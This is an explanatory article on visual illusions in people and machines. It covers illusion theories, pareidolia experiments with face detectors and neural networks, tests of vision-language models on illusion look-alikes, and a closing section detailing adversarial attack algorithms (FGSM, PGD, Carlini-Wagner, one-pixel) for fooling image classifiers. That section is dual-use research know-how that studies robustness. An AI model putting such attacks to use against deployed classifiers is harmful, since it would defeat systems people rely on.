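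The rotating snakes illusion is the best case for an explanation based on wiring alone. A standard model of a motion detector takes two neighbouring points, multiplies the earlier brightness at one by the later brightness at the other, and subtracts the same product with the points swapped. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) calculates how a row of these detectors responds when the snakes pattern suddenly appears on a grey screen. Each output is then proportional to the step in brightness between two neighbouring patches. If the patches are black (0), dark grey (0.1), white (1) and light grey (0.5), the steps are +0.1, +0.9, −0.5 and, back to black, −0.5. These add up to zero, so there is no overall motion signal.

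Real neurons saturate, which means that a doubled input produces less than a doubled output. Taking the square root of the size of each step imitates this:

0.32 + 0.95 − 0.71 − 0.71 = −0.15.

The outputs no longer cancel, leaving a false signal of motion in one direction. If the greys are 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the steps come in matching pairs and cancel under any such compression. The same happens in a version of the model where the pattern jumps sideways, as it does on the retina when the eyes move. The model also predicts that some pairs of greys will make the wheel seem to turn backwards. People do see this, but only weakly, whereas the model predicts backward rotation as strong as the usual kind. The model also assumes that the spacing of the detectors matches the width of the patches.

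Eye movements explain the Müller-Lyer illusion less well. According to a theory from 1905, the fins make the eyes overshoot or stop short, and people judge length from the planned movement. But the illusion also works by touch. Amir and Firestone describe an experiment in which blindfolded people traced raised versions of the lines with a finger and made an error of about 30%, nearly the same as by eye. In later work, people who were more susceptible by eye were also more susceptible by touch. A finger might overshoot too, so these results do not rule out every theory based on movement. They are hard to reconcile with Gregory's theory, because a ridge under the finger does not shrink with distance.

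His theory also has difficulty explaining why the illusion survives when curves replace the fins, and even when the whole figure is reduced to nine dots. Averaging is a simpler explanation. People may find it hard to judge the shaft's length without including the fins, and spread fins make the whole figure longer. Blur in early vision would have a similar effect. Amir and Firestone think that several mechanisms may produce the same illusion, which would explain why so many theories have had partial success.

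### Why knowing the answer doesn't help

People who measure the Müller-Lyer lines learn that they are equal in length but still see one as longer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this a main argument for the modularity of mind, the theory that vision works as a separate system without access to most of what the person knows. Daniel Kahneman concluded from the same figure that people can learn to recognise the pattern and distrust their impression, but cannot choose to see the lines as equal.

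Theories based on wiring predict that an illusion will persist after the viewer learns the truth. If early neurons have already exaggerated a contrast, a belief formed later cannot restore the original signal. The persistence is harder for the inference account to explain, because someone who has just measured two lines that look unequal has overwhelming evidence that they are equal, and a reasoner who used all the evidence would see them that way. The inference must therefore belong to the visual system and use that system's own expectations, which change slowly if at all. The percept is a best guess only in the sense that it is the best guess from part of the available information.

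It may be useful that beliefs can't easily change how things look. Knowing that two lines in a drawing are equal helps only with that drawing, and vision has to deal with new scenes several times a second. If they could, people would also find it harder to discover by looking that a belief was wrong.

### What people learn, and what they don't

If illusions come from expectations, those expectations could be inherited or learned. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues seemed to find strong evidence that they are learned. They showed versions of the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and asked which line was longer. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, experienced a large illusion, while some groups, including San foragers in southern Africa, experienced almost none. The team proposed that people acquire the illusion by growing up among rectangular rooms and buildings,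 an idea called the carpentered-world hypothesis.

Amir and Firestone argue that the hypothesis is almost certainly false. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines chose the one with spread fins when the lines were equal in length, although they had grown up in a tank with only gravel and plants. In 2005, Howe and Purves scanned natural landscapes with a laser and found that image lines with spread fins tended to come from physically longer things than lines with ordinary arrowheads did. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference. The early fieldwork was also inconsistent. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported that the forest-dwelling Urális and Sholagas of India experienced the illusion more strongly than English people, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

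These arguments work well against the claim that carpentry creates the illusion, but they are weaker against the claim that upbringing changes its strength, because a guppy's choices cannot show that all human groups see the figure alike. The wider question is still open. Researchers who compared people in British and American cities with people in a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages have reported large differences on other illusions, including some figures that psychologists had assumed everyone sees the same way.

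People who gain sight late provide a more direct test. *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues, 2015) reports on children aged 8 to 16 who had been blind from early in life until surgery. They immediately saw both the Müller-Lyer illusion and the Ponzo illusion, the earlier example of two equal bars in front of converging lines. According to *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals* (Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2021), the tests took place 48 hours after surgery, which left very little time to learn what corners or converging lines mean. Gregory had reported the opposite in the 1960s, but he studied only one man, who gained his sight at about fifty.

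*Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that the illusion grew weaker with age in children between 4 and 17, and that it was stronger in children born with impaired vision than in others. These results also count against the idea that exposure to corners builds up the illusion, because the illusion should then be stronger in older children and weaker in those with impaired vision.

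The Kanizsa figure seems to be different. Pant and colleagues review a study of people born with cataracts in both eyes who had surgery between 1 and 17 months of age. Those who had gone without patterned vision for more than five or six months were worse at detecting illusory contours, and a later study found the same in people treated after the age of five. The evidence is mixed, though, because other researchers found the deficit after cataracts in one eye but not after cataracts in both. If the deficit is confirmed, the role of learning differs between illusions, since people need early visual experience to see a triangle among the disks but not to misjudge the lines.

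### Whether "imperfect" is the right word

When the stripes are at half contrast, the raw measurement of their speed has an average squared error of 4, the square of the noise. If speeds in the world follow the prior, the biased estimate halves this error to 2. Weiss and colleagues conclude that many motion illusions come from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions" rather than from sloppy computation.

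A percept that is the best available for ordinary scenes can still be dangerous in a particular one. In this example the biased estimate does better for true speeds below about 3.5 degrees per second, which is 92% of cases. At 6 degrees per second its average squared error is 10, compared with 4 for the raw measurement. A driver in fog is likely to be in the fast minority, and a rule that minimises average error doesn't account for driving too fast being more harmful than driving too slowly. (The calculation for missed faces in the last section shows how much the best rule can change when one kind of error does more harm than another.)

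It is nearly wrong to call human vision "imperfect" because of the checker shadow illusion. On a real board, someone who said that B had the lighter paint would be right. A light meter could give the same reading for both squares, but most people want to know which paint is lighter. The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to judge because its cause is disputed. It may come from a good expectation, as the laser scans suggest, or people may be unable to ignore the fins.

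The description fits the snakes best. In Bach and Atala-Gérard's model, the rotation is a side effect of saturation, not a sensible guess about a scene. But even here, not seeing the illusion is a poor sign of good vision. Discover describes a 2026 experiment in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw the snakes move, compared with 16% of a group with an average age of 74. The older group was far more likely to see correctly that the picture was still, but that is little reason to think eyesight improves with age.

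## The same images shown to machines

Machines are useful for testing the explanations in the last two sections because researchers can control what they are trained on. For example, researchers can train a network without pictures of animals and check whether it detects faces in electrical sockets, but they can't raise a child who never sees an animal. The machines' answers are hard to interpret, though. A person who says that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer is usually reporting how it looks, but a model trained on thousands of descriptions of the figure could give the same answer without processing the lines in anything like the same way.

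### Face detectors and face-like objects

Face detectors are programs that draw a box around each face in a photograph. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) tested whether these programs also draw boxes around illusory faces. The team searched a large collection of web images with phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures of real people and animals, and marked the illusory face in each of the 5,000 images that remained. The annotators found 69% of the faces easy to spot, and judged that 53% of the faces were there by design rather than by accident.

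The team tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, one built on the MobileNet network and the other on ResNet50. Both had learned to find human faces from about 40% of a collection of about 32,000 photographs. The team scored them by average precision, which reaches 100% only if a detector finds every marked face and assigns a higher confidence to each of them than to any false alarm. The team then trained the detectors further on different kinds of faces.

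| Extra training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The first two rows show that a detector can learn to find human faces in many poses and lighting conditions and still detect no face in most face-like objects. Pareidolia therefore does not automatically result from detecting human faces well.

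Animal faces helped more than anything else the team tried except training on the face-like objects. Blurring the human faces or adding noise to them made little difference. Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces close about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on face-like objects. In the table, the ResNet50 version closed 50% of the gap, but the MobileNet version closed only 29%.

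The researchers suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people. The experiment supports the slightly different claim that a detector trained on more varied faces accepts more face-like things. Training on masks or cartoons might have the same effect, and that result would provide no evidence about our ancestors' need to notice predators.

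### Why some textures are full of faces

People see faces in wood grain and clouds but rarely in a blank wall or on a gravel path. Hamilton and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason. Suppose that a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region. A random image produces an illusory face if each region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. Let λ be the average number of features of each kind in a region. If features appear independently at random, the chance of exactly one right feature is λe⁻ λ, and the chance of avoiding each wrong kind is e⁻ λ. One region is therefore right with probability λe⁻⁴λ, and all four are right with probability

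P = λ⁴ × e⁻¹⁶λ, where the exponent is −16 times λ.

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 4/λ = 16, so the probability is highest at λ = 1/4. At that density, a region contains one feature of any kind on average, and the chance of a face is about 1 in 14,000. The chance falls to about 1 in 360,000 if features are one-fifth as common, because a plain image has too few of them to make a face. It falls to about 1 in 9 million if they are four times as common, because a busy image nearly always has some in the wrong places.

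To test this, the team showed people random noise that ranged from smooth blobs to fine grain and asked how many faces they saw. People saw the most faces in noise of medium complexity, and the peak was at about the same level of complexity for everyone. The retrained detectors also found the most faces in medium-complexity noise. This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because any system that searches for a pattern with several parts should find the fewest matches in blank images and very fine noise. A prediction of exactly where the peak lies would be more convincing.

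### Five networks with different training

Detectors either draw a box or don't, which says little about how they process a face-like object. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, looked inside five networks instead. All five had the same architecture, VGG16, which is a convolutional network. They differed only in what they learned to do:

- identify individual people and sort objects into categories
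- sort objects only
- identify people only
- sort objects and say whether a picture shows a face, without saying whose
- identify people and say whether a picture shows an object, without saying which kind.

None of them trained on face-like objects, and none had a built-in preference for faces.

Gupta and Dobs gave the networks the 96 pictures from Wardle's experiment and compared the results with the MEG recordings from 22 people. Brain signals and network activity are not directly comparable, so for every pair of pictures they calculated how much a network's responses to the two differed, then did the same for the brain's responses at each moment. If the pairs that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain, the two lists of differences correlate.

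The three networks trained to classify objects matched the brain best, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two. Learning to identify people as well as objects didn't improve the match, though Gupta and Dobs had expected the network trained on both to do best. But this comparison covers all 96 pictures, so a network could score well by representing ordinary objects much as the brain does, regardless of how it represented the illusory faces.

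The networks differed more clearly in which parts of a picture they used. A program covered parts of each face-like object and recorded how this changed the network's choice between "face" and "object". In the network trained on both people and objects, 72% of the pixels in the "eye" region supported "face". In the other four, only 42% to 52% did, and the eyes supported "object" about as much or more. Three of those four relied on the "mouth". People seem to rely most on the eyes when they see such faces, so the network trained on both was the most human-like in this respect.

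These results bear on the earlier question of whether evolution gave people a low threshold for seeing faces. A network with no inherited bias can still represent a socket as partly face-like because of the socket's "eyes", so this kind of response does not require such a bias, though people may have one anyway. However, there was only one network for each kind of training, so the difference in how the networks used eyes could be partly luck. Repeating the comparison with networks that started from other random weights would help test this.

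The timing also matches only partly. In the MEG data, the similarity between illusory and real faces peaked before the similarity between illusory faces and objects. In the network with both kinds of training, the two peaks came in neighbouring layers near the end. Gupta and Dobs think the later peak in the brain may depend on feedback, which these networks lack.

### When a model answers "human"

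Researchers can ask vision-language models directly what they see. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) cut out the face-like regions from Hamilton's images and asked six models to classify each as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. For their main tests, they used regions that annotators had not seen as human.

They also made three controls for each of 400 regions: a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour. If a model answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement, it should do so less often for all three controls. The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the prompt or category text described the options as kinds of face.

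| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| Vision transformer without text | 5% | 9% | 9% | under 1% |

The controls show that only LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on the arrangement, although it and Qwen2-VL look equally prone to pareidolia in the first column. Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 plain patches it was asked to describe, and it gave the same description when it received no image. Its answers must have come from the wording of the question and from patterns learned in training.

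The wording also mattered for the other models. When LLaVA-1.5 got only the names of the five categories, it answered "human" for 11% of the regions and 17% of the backgrounds. When the prompt added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, the model answered "human" for 96% of the regions and every plain patch. CLIP improved when the team replaced "none of the above" with descriptions of actual things, such as a texture that is not a face. CLIP always picks the text that best matches the image, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything an image could match.

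These are small, freely available models, and larger ones may behave differently. But tests of any model need controls, because a model could answer "human" at a high rate whether it sees the face, ignores it, or has no image at all.

Models can also miss what people see. For *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky. Neither CLIP nor OneFormer, a program that finds and outlines objects, detected an animal in any of the clouds. People choosing from a list of nine animals reported at least one in 46% of their responses.

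The team then tried to predict which animals people would see. An image generator altered each cloud to look more like each animal, and the program predicted an animal if OneFormer recognised it after only a small alteration. People saw the predicted animals 11% of the time and the other animals 6% of the time, so the predictions were only slightly informative. Horovicz and colleagues report a larger advantage over random guessing, but they say their random guesser caught only 7% of the animals people saw. They describe it as flipping a fair coin, which should catch about half.

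After watching a short video of a cloud changing into the predicted animal and back, people saw that animal 30% of the time. This shows that a hint can help people see an animal, which is different from predicting what they will see without one.

### Altered versions of famous figures

Networks have made human-like errors on illusions for some time. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe's team reported that PredNet, the video-predicting network from the last section, registered motion in the rotating snakes. In 2019, Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported that visual illusions could deceive convolutional networks too. These networks learned only from images, so they could not have picked up the usual answers from written descriptions of the figures.

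The training data of vision-language models contain the famous visual illusions, along with explanations of what people see and what is really there. A model's response that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal may therefore come from comparing them, or from recognising the figure and repeating the textbook answer.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by showing eight models look-alikes of ten illusions that should fool nobody. In the Müller-Lyer look-alike, the shafts really do have very different lengths. The look-alike for the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, is an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised most of the real illusions, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", these models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions.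 He did not test people, though few would probably misjudge the duck, and he scored the answers himself.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, added 52 human participants and fixed answer options. They asked what each image actually shows and how it appears. On real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people and 61% for Claude 3.5, so GPT-4o seemed to understand illusions better than people do.

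Its advantage disappeared on the look-alikes. On versions of the illusions for which a model had answered both questions correctly, GPT-4o got both right only 14% of the time and Claude 3.5 never did, while people always did. In a typical error, the model correctly said that the left circle appeared bigger but wrongly said that the two circles were actually the same size.

Memory doesn't explain all of these errors. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding circles or other elements that cause the illusion, GPT-4o improved to 52%. Claude 3.5 improved only to 12%, even though much less of the famous figure was left to recognise. It may have tended to answer that two similar shapes were the same.

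### How much of the error is memory?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two causes separately in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* They tested 15 models on 27 illusions, using a test called VI-Probe. For each classic figure, they made altered versions in which the textbook answer is wrong, for example because two circles really do differ in size. They also made copies of the classic and altered figures without the inducers. A model earned credit for an image only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly.

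If a model depends on memory, its accuracy should fall more between classic and altered figures when the inducers are there to remind it of the illusion. Sun and colleagues express this as a ratio:

R = drop in accuracy with inducers / drop in accuracy without them.

For GPT-5, R is (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) = 87.2 / 44.4, or about 2.

| Model | Classic | Altered | Classic, no inducers | Altered, no inducers | R |
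|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

The best evidence for recall comes from GPT-5, which got about half of the altered images right without inducers and almost none with them. Sun and colleagues interpret an R near 1 as competition between memory and perception, and a lower R as weak vision. The first interpretation is less convincing. When R is 1, the drop is the same with and without inducers, and we would also expect this from a model that favours the answer "same" and has no special memory of illusions.

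A bias towards one answer may also explain what happened when the models were told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures by 64 percentage points and lowered it on classic figures by 84. The team concludes that GPT-5 can see the differences once the instruction suppresses its memory. But the average of the two accuracies fell by 10 points, so the instruction may mostly have made the model answer "different" instead of "same".

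The alterations came in ten strengths, and people reliably noticed the change only once it was strong enough. The models' average over all ten strengths may therefore include errors that people would sometimes make too.

Results from a contest based on this problem suggest that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how the image is presented. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the images before showing them to Claude Opus 4.6. To compare two circles, for example, their program removed the surroundings, mirrored one half of the image and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. With these edits, special instructions and a majority vote over five answers, the system got 90.48% of the 630 test images right. The images therefore usually contained the information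 needed to answer correctly, but the program did much of the comparing, so the result isn't strong evidence about what the model can see unaided.

### Is it longer, or does it look longer?

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. Watanabe made new drawings of 25 illusions, varying their colours, sizes and positions, so that a model could not simply match them to a picture from its training data. Each illusion came in three versions: the usual one, one with the inducing elements reversed, and a control without them. For 13 of the illusions, the reversal moves the effect to the other side. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for instance, the spread fins move from the top line to the bottom one. Four drawings of each version made 300 images in total.

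He asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure they were as follows.

| Level | What the model was told or asked |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line opposite the illusion is slightly longer, then which line looks longer |
| 0 | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | The same, with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Which line is actually longer |
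| 3 | That this is an illusion, then which line looks longer |
| 4 | That this is an illusion of length, then the same question |
| 5 | The name of the illusion, then the same question |
| 6 | That the lines are the same length, then which one looks longer even so |

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with and without "thinking", in which a model produces a chain of reasoning before it answers. Watanabe used three wordings of each prompt and ran each wording 16 times. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in total.

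The share of illusion answers is hard to interpret on its own, because the words "even so" encourage the model to name a side. For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe counted only the answers that named a side and calculated D, the share of them that chose the side favoured by the illusion. A model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5, since the illusion favours the bottom line in half of the drawings. The other 12 illusions used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lines look parallel. For these, he subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. He called an effect stimulus-driven if the margin of error excluded 0.5 for D, or zero for the difference.

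| Model | Illusion answers at level 2 | Illusion answers at level 6 | Average D at level 6 | Stimulus-driven effects at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The models almost never gave the illusion answer when asked about physical fact, except for Haiku without thinking, but they did when asked about appearance. They still gave illusion answers after being told the illusion's name or the true answer. Similarly, people still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them.

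The effects were clearest for figures such as the Müller-Lyer lines and the checker shadow. But for five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even on the control images. These were the Fraser spiral (circles that look like a spiral), the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings (still patterns that seem to move), the Kanizsa triangle and, for Haiku, the rotating snakes. In the Kanizsa control, the gaps in the disks faced outwards, so no triangle should appear, yet the models reported one at least 90% of the time. Sonnet reported it more often on the control than on the real illusion. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their summarized thinking before they replied.

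The snakes produced both kinds of answer. In all four settings, the answer was nearly always that the control snakes rotated, although people see no movement in them. But at the neutral level, Sonnet with thinking gave the correct direction for the real and reversed illusions 99% of the time, while Haiku kept giving the same direction.

Sonnet's responses to the false statements are further evidence that the image matters. It usually agreed with the statement about which side was larger on control images, but on illusion images it mostly contradicted the statement and named the side that the illusion makes look larger.

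Watanabe tested only two models, both from Anthropic, and collected no human data. He took the expected answers from earlier research, and some of his drawings may not fool people as intended. Shinozaki and colleagues had this problem with their Ponzo images, which they discarded after finding that only 29% of people saw the expected difference.

The test of physical fact also has a gap, because the textbook answer "same" was correct for every two-sided drawing with inducers. Watanabe included real differences, of 10%, only in the controls, and three of the four settings got at least 99% of those drawings right. A model that recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and repeated that its lines are equal would therefore do just as well at level 2 as one that compared the lines. GPT-4o and GPT-5 went wrong by repeating the textbook answer in this way, and Watanabe's results do not show that the newer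 models avoid doing so.

### What a control image must do

A useful control changes what a viewer should see but keeps the clues that could let a model recognize the famous figure. Watanabe's outward-facing Kanizsa disks do this well. A pair of bare lines is a weaker control for the Müller-Lyer illusion, because removing the fins removes both the cause of the illusion and the clue that could let a model recognize it.

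Reversing the inducers exposes a model that has memorised one answer, but not one that has learned the rule that the line with spread fins looks longer. Watanabe accepts that his models may have learned how people describe such figures. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer "which line looks longer?" The third model's image processing produces an illusion of 28%, the size measured in people.

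| Drawing | Memorised the answer "top" | Memorised the rule about fins | Has the illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines, spread fins on top | Top | Top | Top |
| Equal lines, spread fins on bottom | Top | Bottom | Bottom |
| Spread fins on top, bottom line 10% longer | Top | Top | Top |
| Spread fins on top, bottom line 60% longer | Top | Top | Bottom |

Only the last drawing distinguishes a model that repeats the rule from one affected by the illusion. A better experiment would lengthen the bottom line in small steps and find where the answers switch from "top" to "bottom". If the inducers affect how a model processes length, they should shift this point, and reversing them should shift it the other way. A model that only repeats the rule should not switch at all, or should switch only once the difference is obvious. These drawings would also make the question about the lines' actual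 lengths informative, because "same" would no longer always be right.

VI-Probe comes closest to this, with its ten strengths of alteration and copies without inducers. But its questions are only about whether things are the same or different, so the answers don't show which side looked larger. Watanabe has published the program that drew his figures, and its settings include the length and angle of the fins. Researchers could adapt it to produce the graded series and show the same drawings to people, which would also show whether a model's switching point is near 28%.

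## How algorithms find the pixels to change

The illusions in the last section fool a machine only if it processes them in a certain way. Adversarial perturbations are more dependable because an algorithm computes them against a particular network. The algorithm uses nearly the same calculation that trained the network, but it changes the pixel values instead of the weights, and it aims to raise the loss rather than lower it.

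For the photograph of the dog on the beach, one round of the search has four steps:

1. The attacker's program runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss for the correct label, "dog".
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the 150,528 pixel values. The program now knows, for each value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. The program moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss.
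4. It clips the result. Any value that has moved too far from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 goes back to the nearest valid brightness.

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps and each round moves every value by 3. A value that starts at 100 might go to 103, then 106, then 108, since 109 would exceed the budget. A value that starts at 251 might go to 254 and then stop at 255.

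This attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the program computes the loss for a chosen label, such as "ostrich", and moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers it. Many ImageNet labels are similar, so an untargeted attack can succeed by causing only a minor mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, so they chose random target labels for their ImageNet tests.

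### A single step

The simplest attack takes only one step, of the largest size allowed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1. A targeted version uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

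An algorithm can change every pixel value by ε, regardless of how much each one matters, because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change. Once one value has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε doesn't increase the norm.

A network that computes only one weighted sum shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Its score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Changing the value xᵢ by ε changes the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the change is upward if it has the same sign as the weight. If every value moves in its best direction, the contributions add up to

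ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. The contributions mostly cancel, and the average shift is zero. Because the tosses are independent, the squares of the contributions add up, so the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂.

If all n weights have the same size m, the computed perturbation shifts the score by εnm and the random one typically shifts it by ε√n × m, so the computed shift is √n times larger. The dog photograph has 150,528 values, which makes the ratio about 388. With weights of size 0.001 and a change of 2 brightness steps in every value, the computed perturbation shifts the score by 1.18 and the random one typically shifts it by 0.003. A person would have trouble seeing either change.

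The ratio is smaller if the weights are unequal. If only 1% of the values had any weight, it would be about 39. The ratio grows with the number of pixels, so an attacker can add together more small changes in a larger image.

For small enough changes, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. Whether this explains deep networks' vulnerability is disputed. Goodfellow's team tested both kinds of model on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read digits altered this much. The error rate of a one-layer model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

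A single step works less well on large photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference, probably because the gradient describes the network only near the original photograph, so a long step in the direction it gives can miss the places where the loss is highest.

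### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for the clipping. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated gradient-sign steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD was about the strongest attack possible using gradients alone.

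That was a bold claim, because a search that always goes uphill can get stuck on a low hill. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of two collections and attacked each image from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses for a given image were almost the same. There seemed to be many hills of similar height, so it mattered little which one the search climbed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be a much higher hill that gradient searches rarely find.

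### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. Szegedy's team had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made that approach much more effective. Their L2 attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

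Zᵢ is the network's score for label i before softmax, and t is the target label. With κ set to 0, f measures how far the target's score is below the highest score, and it is zero once the target's score is the highest. From then on, the search only has to minimize the size of the change. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's score exceeds every other score by κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

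The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the best solution is to leave the photograph alone. If it is too high, the search makes a larger change than it needs. In a test on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works.

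They also write each pixel value as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any u, so the program can adjust u freely without clipping pixel values.

Using scores instead of probabilities was important because a loss based on probabilities is nearly flat around the original photograph when the network is almost certain of the right answer. In one alternative that Carlini and Wagner tried, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about half a million times too large by the end.

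The L-infinity norm required a different version of the method, because the gradient of that norm affects only the single largest change. This version penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. The table compares it with the two gradient-sign attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. It shows each attack's success rate and the size of the largest change, measured in brightness steps and averaged over successes only. "Easiest" and "hardest" mean the easiest and hardest targets among 100 wrong labels chosen at random.

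| Attack | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.0 (100%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Repeated small steps | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |

All three attacks look equally good if any wrong label counts. The differences appear only when the attacker wants a particular one.

### Few pixels, and one pattern for many images

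The same approach can minimise the number of altered pixels, which researchers call the L0 norm although it isn't a true norm. A pixel count has no gradient, so Carlini and Wagner first find an ordinary L2 perturbation, restore the pixel that contributes least to it, and repeat the search with that pixel fixed until the attack fails. On ImageNet they had to alter an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels for the easiest label, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, the easiest label took about 6 of the 1,024 pixels.

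Su, Vargas and Sakurai reported in 2017 that they could change the label of most small photographs, and of a much smaller share of ImageNet photographs, by altering a single pixel. An image of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion combinations of position and colour for that pixel, so they searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them.

Changing one pixel could hardly alter the label given by the weighted sum above. With weights of size 0.001, even the largest possible change to one pixel moves the score by at most 0.003, compared with 1.18 for the change spread over the whole image. A one-pixel change therefore succeeds only if the network gives some pixel unusual influence or the photograph was already close to getting another label.

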